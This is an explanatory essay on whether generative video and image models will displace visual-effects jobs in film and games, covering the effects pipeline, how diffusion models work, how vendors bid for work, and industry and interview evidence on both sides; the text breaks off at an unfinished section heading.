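# Will generative image and video models displace visual-effects work in film and games?

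## How visual effects are made and what generative models produce

Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists create or alter by computer and combine with filmed footage, or the equivalent work in a game. They include dinosaurs and space battles, but also many changes that audiences never notice, such as removing a modern pylon from a period drama. Film studios and streaming services buy most of this work from vendors, companies that specialise in effects shots. Game companies also need artists to make the characters, objects and places that a game draws while someone plays it.

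Generative models produce new images, video clips or 3D objects from patterns in their training data, usually in response to a written description. Some of their output now looks much like what a visual-effects vendor delivers, but it is made in a very different way. Much of the disagreement over how these models will affect artists' work stems from that difference.

### One film shot, from plate to delivery

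ScreenSkills' *VFX industry career map*, a 2025 guide from a British training body for the screen industries, describes 29 roles in visual effects. A five-second shot of an actor running down a street while a building collapses in the background could pass through more than half of them.

Work starts before filming. A concept artist draws the ruined street, and a previsualisation (previs) artist builds a rough moving version of the scene so that the crew can plan it. During the shoot, a data capture technician photographs the set and notes the camera's position, lens, focal length and focus. The vendor later receives the footage, called the plate, which shows the actor running past an intact building.

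A matchmove artist then tracks the shot, recreating the real camera and its lens distortion in the computer. Without this step, the digital building would appear to slide against the real pavement. A prep artist removes stray microphones and other unwanted objects from the plate. Meanwhile, a roto artist traces the actor's outline frame by frame (rotoscoping), which takes 120 frames for five seconds of film. This produces a matte, a cut-out that lets the falling building pass behind the actor's hair and hands.

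Other specialists build what was not filmed. A modelling artist builds the tower as a grey 3D shape, a texture artist paints brick and soot onto it, and a look development artist works out how those surfaces should look in different conditions. An environment artist extends the street, and a layout artist sets the framing and the path of the virtual camera. If falling debris has to knock the actor down, the vendor may need a digital double of the actor. A rigging technical director gives the double a skeleton and controls, and an animator uses them to make it fall.

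Thousands of bricks are too many to animate by hand, so an effects technical director writes instructions for a simulation, in which software calculates how the masonry breaks and the dust spreads. The lighting artist matches the digital lights to reference photographs from the set. Banks of computers then render the scene, calculating the colour of every pixel from the shapes, surfaces and lights, and usually save the results in separate layers. The compositor combines those layers with the plate and the matte into one image, and the compositing supervisor checks the image's quality and whether its colour matches the neighbouring shots.

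The director will then want changes, such as having the tower fall half a second later. The effects technical director retimes the simulation, the computers render it again and the compositor updates the shot, while the actor, the street and the camera stay exactly as they were. The shot may go through several rounds of changes before the production approves it and the vendor delivers it.

The ScreenSkills guide lists matchmove, prep and roto as entry-level jobs, along with modelling, texturing, environments and layout. Several of the more repetitive steps are therefore ways into the trade, and automating them could affect newcomers first. According to the guide, large companies employ specialists while small ones need generalists, so software that takes over one step could do most of a specialist's work but only part of a generalist's. The guide gives no headcounts for these roles.

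### What a game needs from the same building

In the film, the collapsing tower only has to look real from one camera position for five seconds, so artists don't have to build the back of it. A single frame can take hours to render, because rendering is done before the audience sees the film, and a compositor can paint over whatever still looks wrong.

A game has no fixed shot. The player may walk around the tower, look up from its foot or climb to the roof, and the game must draw each new view immediately. At 60 frames a second, it has under 17 milliseconds to draw everything on the screen. Game artists therefore strictly limit the number of polygons in the tower's mesh, which forms its surface, and often prepare simpler versions to show at a distance. They add an invisible collision shape so that the player cannot walk through the wall. If the tower can fall, it has to do so whenever the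 player sets off the charge, whichever side the charge is on, and the rubble may need to block the road afterwards. A game character likewise needs movements that blend into one another on command, whereas a film character needs one performance.

Film and game work still require overlapping skills. Film vendors use game engines such as Unreal, and game companies commission pre-rendered trailers and story scenes, which are effectively short films. But a video clip of a collapsing tower that works as a film shot can't be used as a tower in a conventional game, no matter how good it is.

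### How a video diffusion model works

Most current video generators use a method called diffusion. A computer stores a video as a large block of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel in each frame. Five seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 1,280 by 720 pixels takes about 332 million numbers. A network called an encoder first compresses this block. In one common design, it divides the width and height by eight and the number of frames by four, then keeps 16 numbers for each remaining cell, which leaves about 7 million. A matching decoder can turn the compressed block back into pixels with little visible loss.

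Training happens in the compressed form. The system takes a compressed clip, *z*, and a block of random noise of the same size, *n*, and mixes them in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

*mixture = (1 − t) × z + t × n*

At *t* = 0 the clip is clean, and at *t* = 1 only noise remains. The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and a written caption of the clip. Its task is to predict *n − z*, the direction that leads from the clip towards the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared error of that prediction, over a very large number of clips and at every level of noise. (Earlier diffusion models used other mixing proportions and usually predicted the noise itself, but the principle is the same.)

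To generate a clip, the system starts from pure noise. The network predicts which direction leads toward more noise, and the system takes a small step the opposite way. This repeats, typically a few dozen times, until a clean block is left for the decoder. The standard network processes all the frames of a clip together, which helps an object keep its shape from one frame to the next.

Text guides each of these steps. Many systems make two predictions at every step, one with the user's description and one without, and then exaggerate the difference:

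*prediction used = without text + w × (with text − without text)*

A weight *w* above 1 strengthens the description's influence on the clip, but too high a weight tends to make the picture look harsh or artificial. Artists can also steer a model with a depth map, a pose or a reference image (conditioning), or train it further on a production's own material (fine-tuning).

A standard video model outputs the colour of each pixel in each frame, not a mesh, a virtual camera, a matte or a separate layer of dust. The network may well represent something about depth and solidity internally, since the buildings it generates mostly keep their shape as the view moves. But if the director wants the generated tower to fall half a second later, the artist has no simulation to retime. The artist must either generate the clip again, which may introduce unwanted changes, or treat the existing clip as a new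 plate and cut it up using the older methods. Text-to-3D models do produce a mesh.

VFX companies were using machine learning well before generative image and video models arrived. *The Limits of Disruption*, by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, reviews earlier research and lists denoising, rotoscoping, object removal and faster rendering among the tasks such software has helped with. It warns that treating all of this software as one thing called AI exaggerates how far the technology works on its own. The word "denoising", for example, covers two different processes. A render denoiser removes grain from a picture whose contents artists have already built, so that the computers can stop calculating sooner, whereas a diffusion model starts with a block of noise that contains no picture and produces one by removing the noise. A roto tool takes the plate and returns a matte, which goes to the compositor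 just as a hand-drawn one would. Render denoisers and roto tools each speed up one step of the work, while a text-to-video model can bypass most of the steps. But a generative model can also do a small job within the usual process, such as filling the gap left by an erased pylon.

### How studios buy the work

Vendors sell visual effects by the shot and set the price largely by the hours of artists' time required. Cartoon Brew, a news site on animation and effects, explained the bidding process with Mark Russell, an effects supervisor and producer whose credits include *The Wolf of Wall Street*. The production first estimates the work from the script. It then sends competing vendors script pages, storyboards or previs, and a list of shots, often graded easy, medium or hard. Each vendor estimates the hours of matchmove, roto, animation and compositing for every shot and returns a price, often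 with a proposed team and location. The production and the winning vendor later adjust the bid to fit the footage that arrives, and Russell had never worked on a project that ended exactly as bid.

The traditional contract is a fixed bid. Barkan explains in an article for the computer-graphics organisation SIGGRAPH that it sets one price for a set of shots, with no allowance for the extra hours that changes may require. The Visual Effects Society's white paper *The State of the Global Visual Effects Industry 2013* traces this arrangement to the early 1980s, when clients could ask for much less. Vendors told the society that they often made changes without charge because they feared losing one of the six studios that then awarded most of the work. One client replied that vendors who don't enforce their contracts have themselves to blame. The paper relies on a private meeting, interviews and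 a survey that it describes as non-scientific, so it is better evidence that vendors commonly had this complaint than of how much unpaid changes cost.

At least some companies have since loosened this practice. Duncan McWilliam, head of the vendor Outpost VFX, said in VFX Voice's 2020 article *Doing the Bidding of Visual Effects* that his company re-bids whenever the work changes. A producer at another vendor pointed out in the same article that preparing bids is unpaid. Govaere's more recent opinion essay, *VFX Has Grown Up. The Business Model Has Not*, still describes the fixed bid as moving risk from the production to the vendor, because contract terms on changes protect only vendors that dare to invoke them.

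The 2013 paper's most useful point about displacement may be the one on costs. Equipment had become much cheaper, with an artist's workstation costing a tenth of what it once did, so labour was a vendor's main expense and its main way to save money. Software that reduces artist hours therefore cuts the largest item in the budget. The vendor would keep that saving on a job already priced, but probably not for long, since rivals with the same software could bid lower for the next one.

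Vendors have so far saved on labour mainly by moving it. Governments offer tax rebates to attract effects work, and Kathy Chasen-Hay, head of VFX at Paramount, told VFX Voice's *The Global Reach of Visual Effects Today* (2026) that her first budget assumes a blended 25% rebate so that the work can go anywhere. Contracts may also leave perhaps a tenth of the work outside the rebate, so that the vendor can send roto, paint (plate clean-up) and matchmove to India or elsewhere. Chasen-Hay expects AI to reach these "lower-level jobs" first, because a vendor whose software does the roto has less reason to send it abroad. This is one executive's forecast, though she buys such work. If she is right, early job losses could fall largely outside the countries where the films originate.

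Effects vendors have long faced price pressure on this scale. The Carsey-Wolf Center (2018), a media research centre in California, repeats a producer's reported boast that doing the job properly included driving an effects shop out of business, and treats it as an exaggeration that makes a real point. The vendor Rhythm & Hues filed for bankruptcy in 2013, shortly before its work on *Life of Pi* won an Oscar. When Technicolor, the parent of the large vendor MPC, collapsed in February 2025, TheWrap's *The End of Technicolor and Jellyfish Is Implosion of Long-Suffering Visual Effects* blamed the pursuit of tax incentives and the practice of playing vendors off against one another. Because vendors were failing before generative video existed, a closure today is weak evidence about AI unless other evidence connects the two.

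Artists carry much of this instability. Many work on single-project contracts and move between cities or countries to find the next one. Few have had a union. The first VFX contracts with the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) came in May 2025. They covered workers at Marvel, at Disney and on the *Avatar* films, where the unit had just over ninety people. On-set effects workers on several *Star Wars* productions joined the union in July 2026 (Ray, 2026, *‘Star Wars’ On-Set Visual Effects Workers Unionize With IATSE*). At Apple Studios, 17 in-house workers signed up in 2024, and their first agreement took more than two years (Lang, 2026, *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract*). These groups are small, and the Apple contract does not bind the vendors that Apple hires.

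### Four things that "displacement" can mean

Strictly, displacement is a fall in paid human work caused by the technology. In arguments about VFX, people also use the word for events that may involve no such fall. The example of the collapsing building can show how these events differ.

Suppose tracing a running actor once took a roto artist two days, and software now does it in minutes, leaving the artist an hour of corrections to the edges. The software has automated a task, but whether anyone loses paid work depends on what fills the time saved, which could be another shot, a more demanding version of this one, or nothing.

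Jobs disappear when a vendor decides that its next film needs nine roto artists instead of twelve. Because artists work on project contracts, this seldom looks like a dismissal. Three contracts end on their agreed dates, and the vendor offers no new ones. The missing contracts alone aren't enough to identify the cause. The vendor may have bought better software, but the work may just as easily have gone to a city with a larger rebate, or the studio may have made fewer films.

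The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Special Effects Artists and Animators* (updated October 2026), counted 51,900 jobs in 2025 and projects 51,800 in 2035, compared with 3% growth for all occupations. The Bureau says AI may dampen demand for these artists but expects films, television and games to support it. Total employment could hold steady even if many artists leave the trade, since the Bureau still expects about 4,200 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupations. The count also combines film and game artists, so a rise in one group could mask a fall in the other. And it may miss a decline in work among the self-employed, who make up 63% of the occupation, because they may work less in a year without losing a job.

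Generated footage can also appear in films that would not have paid for effects work. A director with no effects budget may generate a collapsing building for a film that would otherwise have had no such scene. A count of generated shots in released films is therefore weak evidence of displacement unless we know what each production would have done without the model. A generated shot took paid work from VFX artists only if the production would otherwise have hired a vendor, rather than cutting the scene or staging it with a physical miniature.

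## The case that generative models will replace most visual-effects work

Some people in film and in AI expect that productions which now hire a vendor will soon generate most of those shots instead. At full strength, the argument has five premises:

1. A model can turn a description, a rough mock-up or raw footage into a finished image, so most of the steps between plate and delivery become unnecessary.
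2. The quality of the images, and artists' control over them, are improving so fast that today's defects will not last.
3. Generating a shot costs far less than the artist hours it replaces.
4. Studios are under pressure to cut costs and will take the saving.
5. Demand for shots will not grow enough to make up for the hours saved.

If all five hold, most paid visual-effects work disappears. The last step is arithmetic, since total hours of work equal the number of shots multiplied by the hours each one takes. To keep the same artists busy, the industry needs twice as many shots if software halves the hours per shot, and twenty times as many if it removes 95% of them.

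### Who makes the case, and what they sell

Nikola Todorovic, a visual-effects supervisor turned software founder, gives the boldest figure. "We can cut production costs by 95%," he told Dean (2026) in *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie*, an interview for the design site Creative Bloq. He has a commercial interest in that claim, since he co-founded Wonder Dynamics, now part of the software company Autodesk. The Wonder Dynamics product, Flow Studio, automates motion capture, camera tracking and character animation, according to his profile on Autodesk's site, *Nikola Todorovic*. His figure also covers whole productions, not just effects. If effects took a fifth of a film's budget, eliminating that cost would save only 20%, so a 95% cut would also require savings on sets, travel, crew and cast.

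Todorovic has consistently said that AI should empower creators and not replace them, according to Autodesk's *Five questions that dominated the AI and filmmaking conversation in 2025*. He said in another interview, with Dean, that synthetic films that swap actors for their likenesses "would be a failure" (*Flow Studio is the AI filmmaking tool built by filmmakers, for filmmakers*). But studios that can save 95% will make their own decisions about how many artists to keep.

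Founders of AI-based studios and toolmakers tend to accept the first four premises and reject the fifth. Jon Erwin, whose company Innovative Dreams made the biblical series *The Old Stories: Moses* with AI-generated backgrounds, told a 2026 industry conference that his team prepared the show in three weeks and shot it in one. TheWrap's *Hollywood's AI Appetite Has Sped Up* reported that his answer to people in Los Angeles who fear for their jobs was "What jobs?" Erwin argues that cheaper methods will bring production back to the city and make new projects possible, and he says *Moses* employs 600 people there. Cristóbal Valenzuela, head of the video-model company Runway, wants studios to spend the money they save on more films because each one is another chance at a hit, according to AI Directory, a site that summarises technology news. Both men need Hollywood's cooperation, which gives them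 a reason to promise more work.

The companies that make the models also have investors to impress. Kling, the video business of the Chinese company Kuaishou, was worth about $18 billion after a funding round in July 2026, and investors expect it to list in Hong Kong, according to Yang's report on its newest model, *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*.

Most people who accept all five premises oppose the technology. An article for the American Intellectual Property Law Association described text-to-video as "the start of creative collapse, unless the world acts". Similar fears helped drive the 2023 Hollywood strikes, in which writers and actors won limits on the use of AI. Animators have also put pressure on one another. Jorge R. Gutierrez joined an Amazon programme for AI-assisted projects in 2026 and left two days later after widespread criticism, TheWrap reported. Opponents also have an interest, since their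 livelihoods are at stake, but they gain nothing by exaggerating how good the software is.

### From a description to a finished image

Typing "a building collapses behind a running man" is the simplest way to skip the pipeline, but the least useful to a director with a particular shot in mind. Models that start from an artist's own material support the first premise better. Seedance 2.5, which the Chinese company ByteDance released in July 2026, accepts clay renders (plain grey 3D mock-ups of a scene) as references, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Kling 4.0, released in October, accepts moving versions of these mock-ups, as well as depth maps, which record how far each point is from the camera (Yang, *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线*, 2026).

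With tools like these, a layout artist could place the tower, the street and the camera as grey shapes, an animator could block out the fall, and the model would generate the brick, soot, dust and light. Texturing, look development, simulation, lighting and rendering would become one step. Seedance 2.5 also edits green-screen footage, so it can generate the surroundings and keep an actor's filmed performance.

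In the most extreme case, Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs*, set in a ruined Paris, without a crew, using 3,229 AI generations in 242 hours (Dean, 2026, *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*). The film is good evidence that one person can now produce this kind of imagery, but poor evidence of displacement, because Mendiboure had had the idea for ten years without being able to make it, and no vendor was going to get the work.

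### Video models from 2024 to late 2026

The second premise has the clearest record behind it.

| Period | Leading models | Longest clip in one pass | Picture | Consistency and editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI's Sora, Runway's Gen-3 Alpha | 1 minute (Sora) | Up to 1,280 × 768 pixels (Gen-3) | Scenes hold together but look dreamlike (Sora) |
| Late 2025 | Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro | 3 to 15 seconds for most models on the market | 1080p | Sound generated together with the picture |
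| Early 2026 | Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 | 15 seconds (Seedance) | 4K at 60 frames a second (Kling) | Several matching shots, with cuts, in one pass |
| Late 2026 | Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 30 seconds (Seedance, Kling), 15 seconds (Google) | 10-bit HDR (Kling) | Edits to one stretch of a clip (Seedance), ten keyframes (Kling), step-by-step changes by conversation (Google) |

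Clip length has improved the least. Sora produced one-minute scenes in early 2024, although only selected users could try the model for most of that year, according to *Generative Video Takes Off*, a review by the education company DeepLearning.AI. At the end of 2025, most models still made much shorter clips. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro led the viewer rankings at that time (SiliconFlow's *Text-to-Video Arena*). But even a thirty-second clip is longer than most film shots.

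Control has changed far more. Seedance 2.0 makes a whole sequence in one pass, which helps characters and places stay the same across cuts (*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, DeepLearning.AI). According to RCTV's *AI Video Stack 2026*, Kling 3.0 could put up to six camera cuts in one generation and was the first model to meet broadcast standards without upscaling. Seedance 2.5 takes up to 30 images, ten video clips and ten audio clips as references, and its users can change a marked section of a clip without altering the rest. Kling 4.0 has keyframes, which are images that the clip must reach at chosen moments. Google promises that Omni 1.2 Flash will change only what the user asks it to (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). These are the right kind of tools for a director who wants a precise change, such as making a tower fall half a second later.

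The picture now holds more information. Ten-bit video has 1,024 levels for each colour, compared with 256 in ordinary 8-bit video, which leaves more room to adjust the colours afterwards. The next advance may come soon. A filmmaker has said that Seedance 3.0 will arrive in late December 2026, though ByteDance hasn't announced a release date or what the model will be able to do (TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026)).

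Most of these descriptions come from the companies selling the models, so blind votes are a more independent check. The testing firm Artificial Analysis shows people two clips made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and converts their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. By mid-2026 Seedance 2.0 had a score of 1,211, against 1,000 for Seedance 1.5 Pro, which was released three months earlier (Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*). On the usual Elo formula, viewers would prefer the newer model's clip about 77% of the time. That is a large gain in three months, but no similar gain followed. Seedance 2.0 was still first in the firm's August ranking of models that animate a still image, five months after its release (Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*). The votes also show only which clip people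 prefer, while a visual-effects supervisor needs to know whether an artist can correct the clip.

Wang reports in *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次视频生成时长升至30秒* that ByteDance concedes Seedance 2.5 has room to improve on the physics of complex movement and on interactions between several subjects. Many effects shots, such as a crowd fleeing a falling building, involve both.

### The price of a shot and the pressure on budgets

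The third premise looks easy to defend at list prices. In August 2026, a minute of 1080p video cost between $0.30 and $24 on the models that Artificial Analysis ranked, and $9.07 on Seedance 2.0. At the Seedance price, a five-second shot costs 76 cents and fifty attempts cost $38. Google then cut its price by 30% with Omni 1.2 Flash (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). In early 2026, Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* described Seedance 2.0 as potentially able to make "million-dollar cinematic scenes in minutes, for tens of dollars". That judgement was based on sample clips that had spread online. Nobody had needed to match those clips to filmed footage or revise them for a client.

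The fee for the model is only part of the cost, because someone has to write the prompts, compare the results and try again. *Catacombs* took four and a half minutes of work per generation. If each generation had been a ten-second clip at Seedance 2.0's price, the model would have cost about $4,900, and Mendiboure's time would have cost more than that at any rate above $20 an hour. The film was still extremely cheap because it needed few hours of work, but a demanding client can add hours quickly. Generation can even raise costs. Connie He, a former Pixar storyboard artist, told TheWrap that using Google's models to style her team's hand-animated short probably made it more expensive.

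Prices might also rise if they do not cover what the models cost to run. OpenAI closed its Sora app in April 2026. RCTV's *AI Video Landscape 2026* gives an estimated peak running cost of $15 million a day, against lifetime in-app revenue of $2.1 million. OpenAI said it closed the app because it wanted the computing power for robotics research. A return to expensive generation still looks unlikely, because studios have alternatives. MiniMax's H3, which anyone can download and run, scored within seven points of Seedance 2.0 in the August ranking.

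Studios have good reason to take any savings generative models offer. Competition between streaming services has pushed production costs up, although the industry veterans interviewed in Lake's *TV and movies are so expensive to produce* (2025) doubted that AI would bring them down by much. Studios and streamers now own several of the largest visual-effects vendors, including Industrial Light & Magic and Scanline (VFX Voice's *What it takes for smaller VFX studios to survive and thrive*). When a vendor needs fewer artist hours, its owner keeps the savings without having to negotiate for them. Netflix has agreed to pay up to $600 million for actor Ben Affleck's AI company, according to TheWrap, and other studios have become more open about their partnerships with AI start-ups (The Citizen's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026)).

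Simone Ferriani, who studies entrepreneurship at Bayes Business School in London, thinks cost pressure is also why promises to keep artists may not last. After Netflix said AI had helped it finish a building-collapse scene in the series *The Eternaut* ten times faster, he warned that "what begins as augmentation often slides towards substitution" (Bayes Business School's *Netflix’s AI moment*). Because vendors bid against one another, substitution could happen without any executive planning it.

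People who make this case offer the least support for its fifth premise. The best defence of it is that viewers' time is limited. Cheaper shots may lead to more films and more effects in each, but people will not watch twenty times as much.

### No pipeline, or the same pipeline with far fewer people

Two forecasts share these premises. In the stronger one, the pipeline disappears. A director describes or sketches a scene, a model returns the final images, and hardly anyone does matchmove, lighting or compositing as a job. *Catacombs* is a small example of this.

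In the moderate version of this case, the steps of effects work remain but each needs far fewer people. Todorovic's product, Flow Studio, fits this version better than his 95% figure suggests. He and his co-founder, the actor Tye Sheridan, built it largely as an extension of existing effects workflows, according to The Ankler, a Hollywood trade publication. They treat compatibility with vendors' pipelines as central (No Film School's *The Filmmakers at Wonder Dynamics Building AI for Filmmakers*). Flow Studio's customers range from single filmmakers and teams of three to five up to large studios. Todorovic expects such tools to spread from social media to commercials and independent films before they reach the major studios (fxguide's *Nikola Todorovic on Autodesk Flow Studio’s new 3D Editor + Canvas*). If he is right, a big film made without these tools today is weak evidence that later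 films will be made without them too.

The cast of Doug Liman's $70 million thriller about the inventor of Bitcoin performed in a bare room, and the production planned for 55 "AI artists" to spend 30 weeks making everything around them (Gadget Review's *A $70 Million AI-Made Movie About Bitcoin Is Coming to Hollywood*). That is 1,650 person-weeks of work, so the film still relied on artists. Whether it needed far fewer of them depends on what it would have required without AI, and the $300 million budget that AI is said to have avoided is only an estimate.

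The moderate version is much harder to refute. The strong version fails if models cannot give a director exact control, or if their output does not fit compositing software. The moderate version holds even with those faults, provided that artists working around them finish each shot in much less time and studios don't order enough extra shots to use up the time saved. If that saving were large, most artists would still lose their work.

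### The evidence that would settle each premise

- **Skipping the pipeline (premise 1)** depends on how precisely artists can direct a generated shot and whether the result fits compositing and animation software. For games, the question is whether text-to-3D models produce usable meshes, or whether world models, which generate an explorable scene as the player moves, can do without them.
- **Fast improvement (premise 2)** depends on the same tests of control, repeated as new models appear. The record of earlier forecasts, such as the film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg's and the consultancy CVL Economics', gives some idea of how far to trust a projection from recent progress.
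- **Lower cost (premise 3)** depends on what finished productions spent, including the hours their artists put into choosing and repairing generated shots.
- **Studios taking the saving (premise 4)** depends on what film and game companies have done so far, and on whether copyright law, union contracts or audiences stop them.
- **Limited demand (premise 5)** depends on how many more shots studios buy when the price falls, which economists call the price elasticity of demand.

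Employment figures bear on the conclusion directly, provided that the effect of AI can be separated from other causes.

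## The case that visual-effects work will persist or grow

There are two different arguments that VFX artists will keep their work. The first is that generative models are limited tools that help with ideas, previs and repetitive tasks, while artists still make the images in the released film because the models lack the control, continuity, image quality and legal safety that studios need. The second is that the models reduce the number of artists on each project, but cheaper effects lead to so many new projects that total work holds steady or grows.

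The two arguments rest on opposite assumptions about the technology, so evidence for one can count against the other. If models remain confined to planning and clean-up, effects will probably not become cheap enough to multiply the number of films. If effects do become that cheap, the models must have overcome most of the limits that the first argument relies on.

### Twelve artists and 26 news articles

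Narayan and colleagues, four researchers in Auckland and Melbourne, provide the most detailed support for the bounded-tool view in a July 2026 study. They interviewed 12 VFX artists with Hollywood credits and analysed 26 news articles from January to June 2025. Two artists were juniors, four were mid-level and six were senior, including a studio owner. The researchers labelled passages with 29 codes, then merged these into three themes. This method can show what kinds of experience people report, but not how common each one is.

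The first theme, "hype and hyperbole", is the gap between public claims and daily work. Executives quoted in the articles said that AI was automating rotoscoping, or soon would, but both juniors were still doing it by hand. Tobias (the interviewees' names are pseudonyms) had heard that juniors would no longer need to, "and then I look at my day and I'm still rotoing". Isabelle, a senior freelancer, was more positive, saying that AI gets a roto artist about 75% of the way. But that may save much less than 75% of the hours if the edges left to fix are the slowest part.

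Julian, the studio owner, described a case in which AI added work. AI-generated designs helped win initial approval, but artists then had to rebuild everything in standard 3D software, which "created more work downstream". He also found AI useful for deciding how to make a shot before he took an artist off another task. The researchers illustrate this with a conversation about why distant buildings look soft, so the help seems to have come from a chatbot and is weak evidence about image and video models.

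Under the second theme, "efficiencies and employment", executives promised savings. Ted Sarandos of Netflix said that *Pedro Páramo*, which used AI to make actors look younger, had a total budget about equal to what *The Irishman* spent on effects alone. The artists agreed that AI saves time in early experiments, but did not expect it to replace them wholesale. Maya, a mid-level artist, said that half her job is interpreting vague notes, such as "Make it cooler but warmer."

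The third theme, "actual application", covers where companies use the technology. According to both the artists and the articles, it rarely produces final images. Isabelle explained that large studios build a picture in layers, whereas everything in an AI image is "baked in". Vincent, another freelancer, said that if the sky is good but the middle distance is wrong, the artist has to regenerate the whole picture and hope, which he compared to Russian roulette. Legal risk also limits use. Julian bans putting proprietary material into public models, and Elena, also a freelancer, prefers open-source tools that run locally.

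An earlier manuscript by Narayan and colleagues reported 15 interviews and included a fourth theme, technical constraints. One artist said that diffusion tools worked best at about 720p and often required compressed 8-bit files. Another tried to replace an actor's face, but the new face changed from shot to shot. In that manuscript, the researchers also concluded more firmly that generative tools redistribute labour "instead of replacing artists". In the published article, they warn that today's constraints are not evidence that AI will leave the industry unchanged.

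### How much weight the interviews can bear

The two juniors' accounts show that automation had not reached every employer in early 2025, but two people are too few to estimate how many it had reached. Their accounts also don't show how hiring changed, since a company whose juniors still trace outlines by hand may employ fewer of them than before. People who had already left the trade for lack of work were probably harder to recruit for the study, and many of those the researchers approached were reluctant to take part because they were frustrated with the state of the industry.

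The artists have a stake in the answer, since their income depends on clients believing that artists' judgement is hard to replace. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that some of the caution about AI may be an effort to protect professional standards. The researchers have a position too. In *AI and visual effects*, an article on their previous study, Narayan, Nairn and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI "should help augment human creativity, rather than replace it".

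Nearly all the artists interviewed for an earlier study in 2023 said the tools were not ready for production. Artists had the same complaint in 2025, after video models had improved enormously. Better image quality had evidently not removed the main obstacles, although artists may also have raised their standards as the models improved.

The news articles add less independent evidence than one would expect from their number, because many of the people quoted in them sell effects or software. One of these articles, VFX Voice's *AI/VFX Roundtable* (2025), is the source of the best-known forecast of fewer artists on more projects.

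A bigger problem is that the interviews took place in the first half of 2025, before Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 and their successors. By January 2026, some vendors were describing roto very differently in VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* (2026). Rob Hifle, head of Lux Aeterna, said machine learning had been "instrumental" in clean-up and rotoscoping, cutting costs and turnaround times. Balakrishnan R, head of Basilic Fly Studio, said AI was doing much of the roto and clean-up work, and even some look development. Both men benefit from seeming efficient, and neither gave figures for hours or staff. But when Hifle says costs have fallen, he is describing a saving in labour, and the juniors' accounts from 2025 cannot show that he is wrong.

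### Which of the limits depend on the models

Some of the study's findings could go out of date with the next release, because drifting characters, jittering edges, low resolution and the need to regenerate a whole picture are faults of particular models. The tools now give users much more control than they did in early 2025, so complaints from then are still a good guide to what to test but poor evidence of how serious those faults are now.

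The legal limits depend more on courts, contracts and where a model runs. A studio can run a downloadable model on its own machines to keep a client's unreleased footage in-house. That meets one of Julian's concerns, but it does not settle whether the model's developer had the right to use its training data. Better images will not remove the reputational limit either. David Lebensfeld, who runs the vendors Ingenuity Studios and Ghost VFX, told VFX Voice that final pixels would change little in 2025, partly because of "sour optics".

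Interpreting vague notes is the best example of work that will outlast any particular model. However good the software becomes, a director may still ask for a shot that is cooler but warmer. Someone has to work out what that means, check the result against the neighbouring shots and answer for it to the client. Vincent's remark that generative tools "don't understand subtext" is a separate claim about the models' abilities, and it could become false as they improve.

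The need for interpretation may not protect many jobs, though. According to *Compositing in the Age of AI-Enabled VFX* (Mazerolle, 2026), the VFX artist and filmmaker Freddy Chavez Olmos often finds out what a client wants by process of elimination. When alternatives cost almost nothing, a director can choose from a dozen, so there is less need for an artist to guess correctly the first time. One supervisor can also interpret notes for many shots. And if interpretation is half of Maya's job, the rest could still be automated.

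### What supervisors and toolmakers said in 2026

Senior people at large vendors still described control as the main obstacle at the start of 2026. In *The Evolving Coexistence of Man, Machine and the Art of VFX* (Hogg, 2026), Paul Salvini, chief technology officer of DNEG, said that high-end work requires complete creative control and that artists struggle to adjust one part of a generated image that is nearly right. DNEG sells high-end work, so it gains if clients believe that cheap tools cannot do it. But it is also developing its own AI tools, so it has little reason to understate what they can do. Steve MacPherson, chief technology officer of Milk VFX, called generative AI "currently a novelty act" and said he was "banking on the need for humans".

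Kevin Baillie of Eyeline, an effects company owned by Netflix, told Hogg that in final-pixel work his teams spend more time "fighting the tools" to get specific, high-quality output. For the building collapse in *The Eternaut*, artists started with a low-resolution version of the apartment block, restyled it with several models, and used a video model to animate the result. They guided the process through many rounds, much as they would have with older methods.

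Baillie also pointed out that generation combines technical steps that are separate in the traditional workflow, so a production can need fewer artists even when artists keep control of the shot.

Other practitioners expect a move from specialists to generalists. Neishaw Ali, head of Spin VFX, told VFX Voice that cross-trained teams would replace separate departments. Ben Abergel, who leads AI production on two experimental short films at the University of Southern California, told Mazerolle, a product director at Foundry, that artists now have to control an entire shot instead of one small element. Abergel's team films actors on a green screen, uses AI to retexture the backgrounds, and refines the results in compositing. Mazerolle presents compositing as central to this new way of working, but he has a commercial interest in that view because Foundry makes the compositing program Nuke and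 paid for his article. Andrew McNamara, who leads generative AI research at the vendor Cinesite, told Hogg he did not know whether specialists would matter less.

Toolmakers outside the traditional vendors also promise artists a continuing role. Nikola Todorovic argues that filmmaking needs "precision, not prompts", according to Autodesk, which sells his Flow Studio on that basis. Barbara Ford Grant, who has written software that connects live-action filming with generated images, told Pennington (2026) that production in the near future will be hybrid, with real performers and practical photography. Hybrid production keeps some of the old work, but the term doesn't specify how much.

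Roland Berger's *AI in VFX* (2026), a consultancy report for studios and investors, shows how close this view is to the moderate case for displacement. The firm says AI is "not replacing VFX artistry", but also that it reduces the time and labour needed for structured, repeatable tasks. Both statements can be true at a vendor that lays off a third of its artists. Most people who defend the bounded-tool view deny that a model will replace the whole pipeline, but far fewer deny that each shot will take less work. If each shot does take less work, the number of jobs depends on how much the total volume of work grows.

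### Fewer artists on each film, but many more films

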